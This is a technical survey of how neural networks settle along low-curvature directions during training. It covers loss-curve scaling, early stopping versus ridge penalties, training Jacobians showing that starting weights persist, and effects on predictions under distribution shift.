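Training a hundred times as long settles only ln(100) ≈ 4.6 more directions when c = 1, but a hundred times as many when a = 1. Knowing that a network is sloppy is therefore not enough to tell whether longer training would help remove the influence of its starting weights.

Measured spectra of networks fall in both camps. ResNet20 resembles the exponential case, though with a large number of directions settling in each tenfold extension of training. The transformer's tail follows a power law, so there each tenfold extension multiplies the number of settled directions more than tenfold. (Bayesian inference leads to a similar count, with the number of data points in place of t.)

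### From settled directions to loss curves

The loss of large networks usually falls as a power of training time, much more slowly than an exponential. The settling law can produce such a curve because a sum of many exponentials with different rates need not look like one.

Take eigenvalues λₖ = k⁻ᵃ, and suppose that direction k contributes an amount proportional to k⁻ᵇ to the loss at the start, with b above 1. At time t, the directions up to about k = t^(1/a) have settled and contribute almost nothing. The rest have hardly moved. Adding up k⁻ᵇ over the unsettled directions gives a remaining loss proportional to

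t^(−(b−1)/a)

For example, if a and b are both 2, the loss falls as 1/√t. Increasing t from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the number of settled directions from 100 to 1,000 and cuts the remaining loss to a tenth.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derived this exponent for a model that learns a linear combination of randomly mixed features. They also allowed for limited numbers of examples and weights. Either limit can leave the error in some combinations of features at its starting value, because the data don't cover them or the model can't express them. Longer training then eventually stops reducing the loss on new data. A direction that is exactly flat on the training set can therefore still contribute error on new examples from the same distribution.

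Li and colleagues added gradient noise and arbitrary learning-rate schedules to this kind of model, then used the resulting formula to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Wang and colleagues fitted a related formula with seven free parameters to one run, and it predicted the loss under a different schedule without refitting.

We can infer little about the spectrum from these successes. Wang and colleagues proved that, without gradient noise, the loss in their model follows a power law if and only if the total starting loss in directions with curvature below 1/t does. The individual eigenvalues don't have to follow one. If the eigenvalues fall as exp(−i) and the contributions to the loss as exp(−i/2), only about ln t directions have settled by time t, yet the remaining loss again falls as 1/√t. So at t = 10,000, the same loss curve is compatible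 with about 10 settled directions or with 100. Conversely, even with a power-law spectrum, the loss doesn't follow a power law in time if the target puts exponentially little weight on the slow directions.

### Starting weights and the paths of training

The settling law also bears on how much networks with different starting weights differ while they train. Mao and colleagues describe earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks that had 600,000 to 50 million weights and differed in architecture and training method. The researchers recorded all the networks' predictions on the images throughout training. About 50 dimensions, out of a possible hundreds of thousands or more, were enough to reproduce 98% of the pattern of distances between these predictions.

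Mao and colleagues analysed linear regression with exponentially spaced eigenvalues. They imagined training many copies of the model from random starting weights and recording the vector of errors on the training examples after every step. Principal component analysis of these vectors then gives the amount of variation along each dimension. They found that the result depends on three quantities: the slope c of the data's eigenvalues, the size of the true weights relative to the starting weights, and the number of steps T.

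Along a direction with curvature λ, random starting weights with variance s² produce errors with variance s²λ. In a settled direction, these errors last for roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, so their total over the run is about s²/(2η). This total doesn't depend on λ, so all settled directions contribute about equally. In an unsettled direction, the errors persist for the whole run but are so small that their total, Ts²λ, is far lower. The contribution of the starting weights therefore stays level up to about direction ln(2ηT)/c and then drops off. This cutoff is nearly the count of settled directions, with an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm because variances shrink twice as fast as distances.

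The true weights add a second contribution, concentrated in a few dimensions. If the starting weights are small compared with the true ones, this contribution dominates, and the paths occupy few dimensions for most training times and slopes. In the examples Mao and colleagues computed, once the true weights were about nine times as large as the starting ones, the paths occupied fewer than three dimensions over a continuous range of conditions. With larger starting weights, longer training brings in more directions and raises the dimension, especially when c is small. Earlier experiments on deep networks are consistent with this in one respect, since networks whose starting weights were very far from the usual scale did not follow low-dimensional paths.

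Mao and colleagues note that the networks' weights differ vastly even though their predictions are similar. The few dimensions come from an analysis of predictions on the training data, which an unsettled direction hardly affects, so they don't imply that the weights are nearly the same.

### Early stopping compared with a penalty on the weights

Stopping training before the slow directions settle is an old way to avoid fitting noise in the data. Statisticians more often use ridge regression, which has nearly the same effect. It fits a linear model by least squares with an added penalty of ½μw² on each coefficient w.

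Suppose training starts from zero. At time t, gradient flow has moved the coefficient along a direction of curvature λ a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the way to its least-squares value. Ridge regression with penalty μ moves it a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the way. Setting μ = 1/t makes the two fractions similar.

| λt | Early stopping | Ridge regression with μ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
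| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that the average squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge coefficients. The bound holds at every stopping time, for any inputs and any true coefficients.

The proof is short. Let g be the fraction from the table, n the number of examples and v the variance of the noise in the answers. The expected squared error along one direction is

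(1 − g)²w*² + g²v/(nλ)

where w* is now the true coefficient. The first term comes from the part of the true coefficient that the method misses, and the second from the noise it fits. Early stopping always has the larger g, so its first term is never worse. Its g is at most 1.2985 times the ridge value, so its second term is at most 1.2985², or 1.69, times as large. Adding up the directions gives the bound.

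The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove it only on average over true coefficients that favour no direction. Under that assumption, early stopping at the best time has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge regression with the best penalty. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, the lowest errors of the two methods differed by only 0.4%.

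In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the true coefficients favour no direction. They proved that, for a broad class of linear problems, the error of gradient descent stopped at the right time is at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge regression, while the error of ridge regression can be much larger than that of gradient descent. The lower rows of the table show why. Ridge regression keeps shrinking the stiff directions noticeably, which raises the error if most of the signal lies there. In one family of such problems with eigenvalues i⁻², the error of gradient descent falls with the number of examples n as n^(−8/9), while that of ridge regression falls no faster than n^(−4/5), even with the best penalty.

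*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the best explicit penalty can be nearly optimal while the best early stopping cannot. The results are probably compatible, because Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors and study how the error scales with the amount of data. If the true coefficients favour no direction, ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible method, and early stopping falls short of it by a modest factor. The best stopping time also depends on the spectrum, and *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) derives formulas relating that time to the power-law exponent and the strength of any explicit penalty.

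Early stopping is in fact exactly equivalent to a penalty, but one whose strength differs between directions. Ali and colleagues showed that the strength along a direction of curvature λ is

λ/(exp(λt) − 1)

This penalty is about 1/t when λt is small, the same as the matching ridge penalty, and practically zero when λt is large. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) recovered it numerically from a linear regression stopped at step 500. Training with the recovered penalty then reproduced the early-stopped coefficients.

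All of these comparisons assume that training starts from zero, but neural networks start from random weights. The same algebra then applies to the distance travelled, w − w₀, so early stopping penalises distance from the starting point rather than from zero. This makes little difference in a settled direction, but a large one in the two-weight example with ε equal to one millionth. At t = 100, w₂ has hardly left its starting value, whereas fully minimising the loss with the matching ridge penalty of 0.01 would put w₂ at essentially zero.

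### Losses that are not quadratic

The exponential law depends on the curvature staying constant as the weights move. A simple case where it doesn't is L = x⁴/4. The curvature at the minimum is zero, so the law would predict no movement at all. But the slope is x³, and gradient flow gives

x(t) = x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t)

At t = 10,000, starting values of 0.1, 1 and 10 have all shrunk to about 0.007, but a starting value of 0.001 is still at 0.00099. At time t, x is close to 1/√(2t) if it started much larger than that, and has barely moved if it started much smaller. The decay is slower than exponential because each halving of x takes four times as long as the one before.

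Adding a little quadratic curvature to a quartic loss barely changes how x decays. With L = ½εx² + x⁴/4 and ε equal to one millionth, the quadratic law predicts that 99% of a starting value of 1 is left at t = 10,000, but only about 0.7% is. The warning by Gutenkunst and colleagues about the quadratic approximation therefore applies to training time as well. A tiny eigenvalue at the end of training doesn't prove that the parameters have stayed near their starting values in that direction, since the curvature may have been larger earlier in training.

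In networks with several layers, the start can matter in another way. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study networks without nonlinearities. When the weights are small and suitably aligned, a two-layer network learns each component of its target separately. If the component has strength s and the network has so far learned an amount u of it, then

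du/dt = 2(s − u)u

The solution is an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first because u is small, then speeds up, and finally approaches s exponentially. From a start of u = 0.001, a component of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.5 and one of strength 0.1 at t = 23. With a start ten times smaller, these times would be about 4.6 and 35. The characteristic time is still about 1/s, so stronger components are learned first, as under the quadratic law. But the starting value also has a lasting effect on the timing, and if training stops during the slow early phase, the component is missing. Gradient noise changes the timing but not the order.

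Another reason language models depart from the exponential law is softmax, the function that turns the last layer's scores for each possible next token into probabilities. Near-certain predictions require very large differences between scores, and the gradient weakens as the model approaches certainty. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if β is the typical size of the scores, the loss is proportional to 1/β and its slope to 1/β². Under gradient flow, β then grows as t^(1/3), so the loss falls as t^(−1/3), even without a power law in the data.

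They checked this in a one-layer model with 128 possible outputs. When the target probabilities were nearly even, the loss fell almost exponentially. When they were sharply peaked, the loss followed a power law with an exponent close to one third. The exponential law should return once the model is close to the target, where a quadratic approximation is accurate. They also found the one-third law in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports the same fit when training time is measured by the summed learning rate.

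This explanation competes with the one based on the spectrum, in which the exponent depends on the data. Both could apply, since a real network has many near-flat directions as well as a softmax. Loss curves alone are unlikely to distinguish them. The exponent Wang and colleagues fitted to their language models was below 1, which is compatible with one third but also with a wide range of spectra.

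In both the quartic and softmax examples, the curvature λ falls in proportion to 1/t as training time t increases. This keeps λt near 1, so the direction remains on the boundary between settled and unsettled however long training continues.

### Momentum, adaptive optimisers and weight decay

Few people train large networks with plain gradient descent. Most add momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous step to each new one. Along a slow direction, successive steps point the same way and accumulate, which multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − m). With the common choice of m = 0.9, these directions settle ten times as fast. After 10,000 such steps at η = 1/λmax, a direction with a relative curvature of one ten-thousandth has practically settled, but one with a relative curvature of one millionth still has 90% of its starting distance left to cover.

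Adam can help much more in favourable cases. In the two-weight example, the gradient along w₂ is a millionth of the gradient along w₁ at the same distance from the minimum. Adam's rescaling cancels this difference, so both weights initially move at about the same speed. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no noise in the gradients, w₂ would move from 1 to near 0 in roughly 1,000 steps.

This advantage is smaller in real networks for two reasons. First, when noise from errors in the answers dominates the gradients, the typical size of the gradient along w₂ is proportional to √ε, so dividing by it narrows the gap in speed from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. Second, Adam rescales individual weights, while the slow directions of a network are usually combinations of many weights. Meterez and colleagues found that the tail of the Gauss-Newton spectrum kept its shape after Adam's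 rescaling, so slow directions remain, though not necessarily the same ones. Other optimisers need their own analysis. With Muon, a newer method, Wang and colleagues had to match the ratio of batch size to the square of the learning rate before the loss curves nearly coincided.

Weight decay has a more predictable effect. Each step shrinks all the weights by a small fraction, the learning rate η times a decay coefficient δ. With plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding δ to the curvature in every direction, as Mao and colleagues note for linear models. No direction is then flat, and even in a direction that the data don't constrain at all, the starting value decays with a time constant of 1/(ηδ) steps.

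With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, which are typical for language models, the time constant is about 33,000 steps. Along an otherwise flat direction, 74% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and 5% remains after 100,000 steps. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the 100,000 steps, its sum is halved and 22% remains. The same figures hold for AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, because it applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient.

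Weight decay, however, pulls the weight toward zero rather than toward the value that best fits the data. Along a direction with curvature λ, the weight ends up at λ/(λ + δ) times its best-fit value, which is again the ridge formula. If λ is a thousandth of δ, the starting value eventually has no effect, but the weight reaches only about 0.1% of its best-fit value.

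## Do trained networks keep their initial values along these directions, and does it show on new inputs?

The settling law predicts that a starting value survives training wherever curvature multiplied by training time is small. The law assumes a quadratic loss, so it needs checking in a real network. The direct test is to change the starting weights slightly, repeat the training exactly, and measure how much of the change remains at the end. Belrose and Scherlis did the equivalent for every direction of a small network at once.

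### Differentiating a training run

With the training examples in a fixed order, the final weights are a function of the starting weights. Belrose and Scherlis computed the derivative of this function, which they call the training Jacobian. It is a square matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is

∂wᵢ(final)/∂wⱼ(start)

A small change δ to the starting weights changes the final weights by Jδ. The singular value decomposition of J pairs directions in the starting weights with directions in the final weights. Each pair has a singular value σ, and a small change of length ℓ along the starting direction becomes a change of length σℓ along the final direction. For a quadratic loss, the two directions in a pair are the same up to sign and σ is the settling law's factor exp(−λt), so σ stays near 1 for an unsettled direction.

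The network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons and classified 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. Of its 4,810 weights, 4,096 connect pixels to hidden neurons, 640 connect hidden neurons to the ten outputs, and 74 are constants (biases) added to these sums. After 25 epochs (passes through the data) of SGD with momentum, its training loss was close to zero.

| Directions | Singular values | What training does to a small change in the starting weights |
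|---|---|---|
| about 500 | above 1, some by orders of magnitude | amplifies it and turns it somewhat |
| about 3,000 | extremely close to 1 | leaves it almost unaltered, in size and direction |
| about 750 | below 1 | partly cancels it |

The counts are rough and leave out about 560 directions, because the groups have no sharp boundaries. The 3,000 directions in the middle row, 62% of the total, span what Belrose and Scherlis call "the bulk", though "the unmoved subspace" is a more descriptive name.

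A singular value of 1 means that a change to the initial weights along that direction survives training. The weights could still move along it, if training moved the original and the altered network by the same amount. Belrose and Scherlis checked this separately and found that the weights moved little along such directions compared with the others.

The paper doesn't mention weight decay for these runs, but there can't have been much. Decay with coefficient δ would have multiplied the singular value of every flat direction by about exp(−δt), so with substantial decay, 3,000 values could not have stayed so close to 1.

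### What makes a direction unmoved

A derivative describes only very small changes, so they also retrained the network after larger ones. They shifted the starting weights along a randomly chosen unmoved direction by amounts from 0.001 to 1,000. The final weights shifted by almost exactly the same amount along that direction and very little in any other. The largest shift was more than 100 times the length of the whole starting vector, if the starting weights had a variance of 1/64, a common choice for neurons with 64 inputs. But along the direction with the largest singular value, the linear prediction failed for shifts between 0.1 and 1.

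The chosen direction was probably flatter than one with a constant curvature of one millionth. At that curvature, a shift of 1,000 would raise the loss by half a unit, which is large enough that training would likely respond. However, the paper shows only one example.

Belrose and Scherlis compared the unmoved subspaces from different training runs to find out what they depend on. Two runs from independent random starts had unmoved subspaces that overlapped far more than random subspaces of the same size would. The same was true of two runs from the same start, one trained with the correct labels and one with shuffled labels. But when they replaced the digit images with white noise, very few singular values were close to 1, so the unmoved subspace almost disappeared.

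The inputs are therefore the main reason these directions stay unmoved in this network. Symmetries of the architecture, exact or slightly broken, don't depend on the images. If they were enough to keep 3,000 directions unmoved, most of those directions should also have stayed unmoved when the network was trained on white noise. The broken symmetries that Kühn and Rosenow describe may still lower the curvature, but apparently not by enough to stop training from moving the weights along these directions.

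In one larger test, Belrose and Scherlis trained LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, on the MNIST handwritten digits for three epochs with Adam and no regularization. Again, most singular values of the Jacobian were very close to 1. The Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days. Belrose and Scherlis did not obtain the corresponding directions, so they could not test how those directions affect this network's behaviour.

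### The effect on predictions

For the small network, they shifted the trained weights by one unit along each singular direction and measured how much the predictions changed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Shifts along the unmoved directions had virtually no effect on held-out digits, while shifts along the other directions had a noticeable effect. On white noise, both kinds of shift had about the same effect. On digits with inverted colours, the effect of shifts along the unmoved directions was no longer dramatically smaller than that of the others, probably because inversion turns the dark background bright, so weights on pixels that were nearly always dark now multiply large numbers.

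A short formula connects these results to curvature. Let δ be a small displacement of the weights, and expand log p(y|x) to second order in δ. The first-order term vanishes on averaging over the network's own answers y, because their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. For the same reason, the average second derivative of log p(y|x) is minus the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(y|x). Averaging over inputs from a distribution Q then gives

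change in predictions on Q ≈ ½δᵀF_Qδ

where F_Q is the Fisher matrix computed on Q. If P is the training distribution, the same displacement changes the predictions there by ½δᵀF_Pδ. Near-flat directions are those where F_P is tiny, and nothing in this forces F_Q to be tiny too. (The formula measures how much predictions change, which need not make them worse.)

In a closely related comparison, Belrose and Scherlis computed the matrix of derivatives of all of a randomly initialised network's log-probabilities with respect to its weights. Directions with near-zero singular values in this matrix have almost no effect on the outputs. They found 597 such directions on the held-out digits and only 65 on white noise. The 597 overlapped strongly with the unmoved subspace, while the 65 overlapped with it no more than a random subspace would.

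The 65 directions that are flat on every possible input probably come from the same output-layer symmetry as in Kühn and Rosenow's network, which gives one such direction for each of the 64 hidden neurons and one for the output biases. ReLU neurons would add another 64, so the hidden neurons presumably used a different activation function. The remaining 532 directions are flat only on digits.

But at most 597 of the 3,000 unmoved directions seem to have no effect on the network's predictions for digits. The other 2,400 or more seem to have an effect too weak for 25 epochs of training to move the weights along them. So most of the unmoved subspace is probably near-flat rather than exactly flat, and the direction that withstood a shift of 1,000 may have been one of the flattest. This is only suggestive, because the count of 597 comes from the weights before training.

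The tests with unit shifts may also understate how much two trained networks can differ, because the networks differ along all 3,000 unmoved directions at once. With a starting variance of 1/64, the distance between them within the unmoved subspace would be about √(2 × 3,000/64), or nearly 10.

### A regression with two features

The two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the target is now x₁ + x₂, so both weights should be 1. During training, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 0.0001. On new inputs after training, both have variance 1. Two copies of the model start with w₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. Both learn w₁ almost at once, but the distance of w₂ from 1 shrinks as exp(−0.0001t), where t is training time.

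| Training time t | w₂ in the two copies | Training loss | Loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 and −0.36 | 0.00001 and 0.00009 | 0.10 and 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 and 0.45 | 0.000002 and 0.00002 | 0.02 and 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 and 1.00 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| any length, if x₂ is always 0 in training | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0 | 0.13 and 1.13 |

At t = 1,000, the copies differ by 0.90 in w₂. If the model's answers have Gaussian noise of variance 1, F_P has 1 and 0.0001 on its diagonal and F_Q has 1 and 1. By the formula, the copies' predictions differ by 0.00004 on training inputs, so someone who stopped training at this point and checked only those inputs would see two equally good models. On new inputs, the predictions differ by 0.41.

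Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 would eventually bring both copies to w₂ ≈ 0.01. They would then agree, but each would have a loss of about 0.49 on the new inputs.

With many weights, the same reasoning gives the spread of predictions between runs with different random starts. Suppose the starting weights are independent with variance s², and let g now be the gradient of the prediction at a new input. In a linear model, the variance of the prediction is

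s² Σⱼ exp(−2λⱼt)(ξⱼ·g)²

where ξⱼ is the eigenvector with curvature λⱼ. Settled directions drop out of the sum, and unsettled ones count in full. This is nearly the square of the score that Madras and colleagues use to flag unreliable predictions. They proved that, to first order, their score is proportional to the standard deviation of a prediction under random shifts of equal size in all the low-curvature directions. The settling law suggests a natural cutoff for the score, which is to include only directions with curvature below 1/t.

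### When undetermined weights still predict well

Sloppy models in biology seem to contradict all this, since they often predict well under conditions quite unlike those used to fit them. Gutenkunst and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of such a prediction, based on a quadratic loss. For n measurements with noise of variance 1, it amounts to

variance of the prediction = Σⱼ (ξⱼ·g)²/(nλⱼ)

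In a linear model with squared error, the average of (ξⱼ·g)² over the training inputs is exactly λⱼ, which cancels the factor 1/λⱼ. For an input like those in training, every direction, stiff or sloppy, therefore adds about 1/n to the variance, even though 1/λⱼ grows without limit as the curvature falls. With ten parameters and 1,000 measurements, the variance is about 0.01 even if the eigenvalues span ten orders of magnitude.

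New conditions change this only if they raise (ξⱼ·g)² along a sloppy direction. In the two-feature model, suppose x₁ varies ten times as widely as before while x₂ still hardly varies. These inputs are a long way from the training data, yet the position of w₂ remains irrelevant. What counts is the ratio

δᵀF_Qδ/δᵀF_Pδ

along the displacements that training leaves undetermined. When x₂ spreads out, this ratio is 10,000 along w₂. When only x₁ spreads out, it stays at 1.

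For the same reason, Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend fitting all the parameters of a sloppy model together rather than measuring each one directly. Suppose a prediction depends on the sum of two parameters, and a fit determines the sum to within 0.01 but each parameter only to within 10. The prediction is then accurate to 0.01. Measuring each parameter separately to within 0.1 determines each one a hundred times more precisely, but their independent errors add up to an uncertainty of 0.14 in the sum.

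The cause of a model's sloppiness may partly explain whether new conditions depend on the same parameter combinations as the old ones. Mao and colleagues argue that the older sloppy models are sloppy because they have limited flexibility and can't produce a wide range of predictions whatever their parameters. A deep network can fit almost anything, and they attribute its sloppiness to the structure of the data. A combination that is unimportant because the model is inflexible should stay unimportant under many new conditions, but new data can make a combination important if it was unimportant because of the original data.

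Even when a model's flexibility is limited, a poorly constrained coefficient can affect predictions outside the range of the data, as their model with shrinking Taylor coefficients shows. Suppose the k-th coefficient can be at most 2⁻ᵏ. Between −1 and 1, the tenth coefficient changes the output by at most 0.001, so measurements there barely constrain it, and an error in it barely affects predictions there. At x = 1.9, however, it can change the output by 0.6.

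### Milder shifts

White noise and inverted colours are very far from ordinary digits, and most practical shifts are smaller. Madras and colleagues tested a subtler change on four tabular datasets. They added features to the training data that were linear combinations of two existing features, so the data didn't determine how a model should divide its weight between a new feature and the two it came from. For some test inputs, they drew the new features independently, which broke this relation but kept each feature's values ordinary. Their score detected these inputs better than methods based on distance from the nearest familiar example, even with some noise in the original relation, so low-curvature directions can matter even when each feature of an input looks ordinary.

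*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives clearer evidence of damage. It studies Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many sets of weights, drawn according to their probability given the data and a prior distribution. Some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image, so the data don't constrain the weights on these pixels, and each draw takes them at random from the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes these weights toward zero.

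On clean digits, a fully connected Bayesian network and an ordinary one were both about 98% accurate. With Gaussian noise added to the images, the Bayesian network fell to 43% and the ordinary one to 71%. The two networks differ in more than their edge weights, so Izmailov and colleagues also tried adding noise only along the 50 combinations of pixels that varied least in training. This badly hurt the Bayesian network and hardly affected the ordinary one. With noise along the 50 that varied most, the two were similarly robust.

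They then changed the prior so that first-layer weights had little variance along inputs that barely vary in training. In a convolutional network on MNIST, this raised accuracy under moderate Gaussian noise from 33% to 58%. It barely helped when the corruption made the whole image brighter. They attribute this to a separate problem with the sum of the weights in each filter.

A network trained from random weights without weight decay resembles one of these random draws along the dead pixels, except that its weights there have the variance of the starting distribution, which is usually small. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained by SGD without regularization were still competitive on corrupted MNIST, although regularization helped with some corruptions, including Gaussian noise. When they drew the starting weights uniformly from ranges from ±0.001 to ±1, narrower ranges gave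 better accuracy on most corruptions.

This fits the idea that leftover starting values do harm in proportion to their size, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because a larger starting scale also changes the rest of training.

Averaging over several networks may not remove all of the effect of their leftover initial weights. In a linear model, these weights' contributions to the average prediction cancel if the weights average zero. They generally don't cancel in a network with ReLUs, because replacing negative signals with zero makes the average output depend on how large a neuron's random inputs are.

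### Larger networks

Computing the full Jacobian of a large network is impractical, so the evidence for large networks is indirect. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 using plain SGD with a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128. They multiplied the usual random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. All the networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the gap.

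With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. With a standard SGD recipe, including a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, it was zero. Weight decay had to act for long enough to matter. At a learning rate of 0.01, a decay coefficient of 0.001 left a gap of 17.4 points, while a coefficient of 0.005 left a gap of less than 1 point. Allowing for the falling learning rate, decay alone would shrink a starting weight to about 63% of its initial value with the smaller coefficient and about 10% with the larger one.

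These experiments show that starting weights can have lasting effects in a realistic image network, and that common training recipes can erase those effects. But a change in overall scale is large and affects how the network learns everything, which is presumably why it changed accuracy on ordinary test images. The shifts within the unmoved subspace had almost no effect on ordinary images. Das and colleagues did not test inputs from other distributions, so their results don't show whether a standard recipe also erases the smaller, hidden differences.

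In *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2026) come closer to showing such hidden differences, though in networks of only 410 weights. They repeatedly pushed all the weights of a trained digit classifier up and down by a total of 0.001, letting gradient descent restore the fit after every small step. After many cycles, pushes of up to 0.001 were reversible and larger ones were not, so one could recover the size of the past pushes from the weights. The loss on test digits did not visibly change. Their loss function is exactly zero once the network classifies every training example with enough margin, so the experiment concerns exactly flat regions. They did not try unfamiliar inputs either.

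For language models, the closest counterpart to the white-noise test uses sequences of random tokens. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 such sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, to an untrained transformer with 1.2 billion weights. With one random seed, one token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. With another seed, a different token was the top prediction for 6.35%. They report that, even after extensive training, such preferences persist strongly enough to distinguish models that differ only in their seed.

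By contrast, *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using classifiers to try to tell apart language models trained on the same data in the same order from different starting weights. It reports that the models' behaviour converged as training continued to a trillion tokens.

The two findings could both be right. Training constrains models' outputs on ordinary text but hardly at all on random tokens, so models might come to agree on the former and still disagree on the latter. That would match what Belrose and Scherlis saw with digits and white noise. But neither language-model study traces the differences to particular directions in weight space, and the seed could also affect the trained model through the directions in which training amplifies small differences.

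## Does slow movement along low-curvature directions still improve the model late in training?

Belrose and Scherlis found directions along which training hardly moves the weights. These directions therefore contribute almost nothing to the fall in training loss. The weights do move along many other low-curvature directions, but slowly. For some years this slow movement also seemed unimportant, because nearly all of the gradient points in other directions.

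### Where the gradient points

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) compared the gradient with the Hessian's top eigenvectors. In a classifier with k classes, about k of the Hessian's eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace. With ten classes, this subspace has about ten dimensions, however many weights the network has.

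They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD, and computed the gradient and the Hessian over the whole training set. The share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the dominant subspace was small at the start but soon rose close to 1. After about 100 steps, the subspace changed little, but the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

This suggested that learning might happen almost entirely in those ten dimensions. A small step against the gradient g, with learning rate η, lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² comes from the dominant subspace, a step confined to that subspace should lower the loss almost as much as a full step.

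### Removing part of each step

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They trained each with ordinary SGD until, on a running average, the dominant part of the gradient had more than 95% of the full gradient's length. They then continued training in three ways: with ordinary SGD, with only the dominant part of each step, and with only the rest. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

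When each step kept only its dominant part, the loss stopped falling and, in the long run, rose slowly. When each step kept only the rest, the loss fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though removing the dominant part took away most of each step's length. The networks were far from fully trained at the switch, with training accuracy around 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

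The cause is gradient noise. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, the dominant share of the gradient dropped almost immediately to near zero, and it returned when they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space. A loss with two weights reproduces all of this:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

At each step, SGD uses the gradient of either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random with equal probability, so the average is the gradient of L. With η = 0.0001, x comes close to zero within a few dozen steps, but the noise keeps pushing it away. When y is 0.5, x is typically about 0.01 from zero. At x = 0.01, the gradient of L is (10, 0.5), so its x component is 99.9% as long as the whole gradient, even though y contributes 0.125 to the loss and x only 0.05.

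On average, the gradient step along x then lowers the loss by 0.0125, and the noise in the same step raises it by 0.0125. The step along y lowers the loss by only 0.000025, but nothing undoes it, and after 10,000 steps y has shrunk to 37% of its starting value. The estimate η‖g‖² is misleading because it ignores the noise, and the curvature of 1,000 multiplies the noise's effect on the loss.

High learning rates produce the same pattern without noise. In full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue can grow until it reaches the stability limit of 2/η, and the weights then oscillate along the dominant directions. Progress again stopped when the steps were confined to the dominant subspace, while removing the part of each step in that subspace did no harm.

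Common optimisers seem to increase movement along low-curvature directions. Song and colleagues measured the effective learning rate inside and outside the dominant subspace during the transformer's first 1,000 full-batch steps. Adding momentum of 0.9 to gradient descent raised the rate outside the subspace from 0.010 to 0.083, close to the tenfold gain expected for slow directions, but lowered the rate inside it to 0.007. For Adam with momentum, the rate averaged 2.66 outside and 0.0004 inside.

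### Later experiments

The dominant directions matter at the start of training. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) switched to steps along only the dominant directions at step 30, and the loss kept falling until about step 50. The settling law predicts something like this, since the directions with the highest curvature settle first.

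Later in training, when the dominant directions were left out at higher learning rates, the largest eigenvalues kept growing and training often diverged. The dominant part of the step therefore apparently helps to keep the curvature under control. Zakarin and Singh also varied the weight on each part when training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. More weight on the non-dominant part gave the lowest training loss, but relatively more weight on the dominant part gave the highest test accuracy. A lower training loss therefore did not always mean a better model, even on the same kinds of pictures as those used in training.

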